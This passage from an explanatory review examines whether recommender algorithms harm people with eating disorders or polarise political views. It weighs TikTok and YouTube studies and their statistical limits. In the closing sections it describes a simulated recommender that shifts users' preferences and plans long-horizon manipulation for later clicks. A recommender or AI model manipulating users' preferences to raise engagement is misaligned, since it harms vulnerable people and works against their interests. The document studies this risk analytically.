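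The later study, *Blurring the Boundaries* (Griffiths, Martyn and colleagues, 2026), examined what happens when people with eating disorders encounter videos about recovery. It again had 42 participants with a diagnosis, who downloaded their TikTok viewing data and filled in a symptom questionnaire. Each had received an average of 5,871 videos in a month. According to the hashtags, an average of 139 of these were about recovery and 39 promoted eating disorders.

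People who received many recovery videos also tended to receive many harmful ones. The correlation was 0.91, and still 0.81 after the researchers adjusted for the total number of videos each person received. The two kinds of video are also hard to tell apart. Half of the 250 posts with recovery hashtags that the researchers examined contained elements that could reinforce an eating disorder, such as weight comparisons or calorie counts.

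This time neither kind of video was significantly associated with the severity of symptoms. But with 42 people, the study had only a 50 per cent chance of detecting a moderate correlation of 0.3, and a 9 per cent chance of detecting one of 0.1. It also measured viewing and symptoms over the same month, so even a clear correlation would not have shown which came first.

*#ForYou?* tested experimentally whether such videos do harm. Briefly watching pro-anorexia TikTok videos worsened women's body image and made them more accepting of society's beauty standards. The experiment measured these changes in mental state directly, but not how long they lasted. The researchers chose the videos, so it also didn't test TikTok's recommender. Connecting the two findings would require changing the recommendations that vulnerable people receive and tracking their symptoms, which raises ethical problems unless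 the new recommendations are meant to reduce exposure.

Loughborough University's *New research shows social media algorithms can both harm and help people* describes interviews with 31 British adults who have or had eating disorders. Participants said they repeatedly got weight-loss and beauty videos while looking for help with recovery, but also found support on the same platforms. They can describe how a feed felt, but they can't know why the system chose a particular video.

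### Audits of political recommendations

Research on political content, by contrast, has used random assignment and measured opinions directly, but has not examined a vulnerable group. *Short-Term Exposure to Filter-Bubble Recommendation Systems Has Limited Polarization Effects* (2025) reports four experiments with just under 9,000 people on a site that resembled YouTube. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, the researchers randomly assigned people to balanced recommendations or to "slanted" ones, which favoured the political side of the video they had just watched.

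The slanted recommendations had no detectable polarising effect on people's attitudes in the short term. The design is good at distinguishing recommendations that change attitudes from those that serve existing ones, because the groups differed only by chance before they saw the recommendations. The result is good evidence against the idea that a single session of one-sided recommendations radicalises the average viewer.

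The researchers say that they cannot rule out effects of long-term exposure or effects on small, vulnerable groups. If each experiment had 2,200 people in two equal groups, the smallest average difference it would reliably detect is roughly 0.12 standard deviations. If the recommendations affected only 2 per cent of people, those people's opinions would have to move by six standard deviations to produce that average, and almost nothing moves anyone's opinion that far. Adjusting for people's earlier opinions would make the experiments more sensitive, but probably not enough to detect effects on such a small group. The recommendations also followed a fixed rule and did not learn which viewers were easy to influence.

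*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, 2024) used automated accounts on YouTube to estimate what people would have watched if they had simply followed the recommendations. It concluded that, at least since YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, what people watch mostly reflects their own preferences, and that any effect the recommendations had was a moderating one. When accounts with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, their homepage recommendations gradually became more moderate too.

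This design isolates the recommender's contribution to what people watch, but it can't measure the influence that matters most here, changes in users' preferences, because a bot has no opinions to change. If years of recommendations had shaped someone's preferences, the result would appear in the audit as that person's own taste. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, once the recommender has polarised a left-wing user, it mostly recommends what that user now prefers. An audit that started at that point would make it look as if the recommender were only serving an existing interest.

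### What a one-step predictor would do anyway

A system that predicts only a user's next response could produce most of these patterns without representing vulnerability as such. Even if the system does not recognise illness, a moderate difference in predicted interest is enough to produce the 44-fold difference in harmful videos, because a feed shows only the very top of a long ranked list.

Suppose a recommender's scores for candidate videos follow a bell curve, and only videos at least three standard deviations above the healthy group's average reach the feed. For healthy users, about one harmful video in 740 gets through. If harmful videos score 1.5 standard deviations higher for people with eating disorders, about one in 15 gets through. These users would receive about 50 times as many harmful videos only because the system predicts that they are more likely to watch them, which is also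 why it would show a guitarist many guitar videos.

A one-step predictor could also recommend videos that risk relapse to someone recovering from an eating disorder. Imagine an embedding whose first number mainly reflects whether a video is about eating disorders, while the second weakly reflects whether it encourages recovery. A recovery video is at (2, 0.5), a harmful one at (2, −0.5) and a football video at (0, 1). Someone who has watched only recovery videos is also at (2, 0.5). Multiplying the user's numbers by the matching numbers for each video and adding the results, as X's system does, gives the recovery video a score of 4.25, the harmful video 3.75 and the football video 0.5. The harmful video ranks second because the topic affects the score much more than whether the video encourages recovery.

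Better predictions would not necessarily fix this. Even if the embedding separated the two kinds of video perfectly, the predictor would still recommend the harmful ones if people trying to recover also watched them to the end. It is not trained to distinguish people who watch with pleasure from people who watch with dread, as long as both keep watching. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that recovery hashtags act as signals of vulnerability. A recommender can use such a signal without anyone labelling it, just as Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to use a preference for red.

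The predictor can also change a person's interests unintentionally. If a harmful video increases someone's interest in dieting, the predictor will score similar videos higher, and the person will get more of them. The system benefits from the change it caused, but that later benefit played no part in choosing the first video. An observer who sees only the resulting feed cannot tell whether the change was planned.

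Facebook's clickbait result fits the same explanation. A one-step predictor scores clickbait highly because people click on it. Engineers decided what counted as low quality and added the penalties that limited clickbait.

To test whether a feed responds to an eating disorder itself, researchers would need to compare patients with people who watch as many dieting videos but don't have the disorder, such as athletes or dietitians. If the patients still received more harmful videos, the feed would be responding to something beyond the topic, perhaps a pattern of late-night or repeated viewing that accompanies the illness. Even then, the system might be using that pattern only to predict the next view.

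A long-horizon plan would produce a different pattern. In the table-based simulation, the program showed left-wing users articles they rarely clicked on because this led to more clicks later. On a real platform, the equivalent would be a series of recommendations that scored badly on every immediate measure, went mainly to people who would respond to them later, and stopped once those people had responded. None of the studies of TikTok, YouTube or Facebook described here reports such a pattern. They were not designed to look for it, and outsiders would have trouble detecting it because they can see which videos a person received but not how the system scored the videos it passed over.
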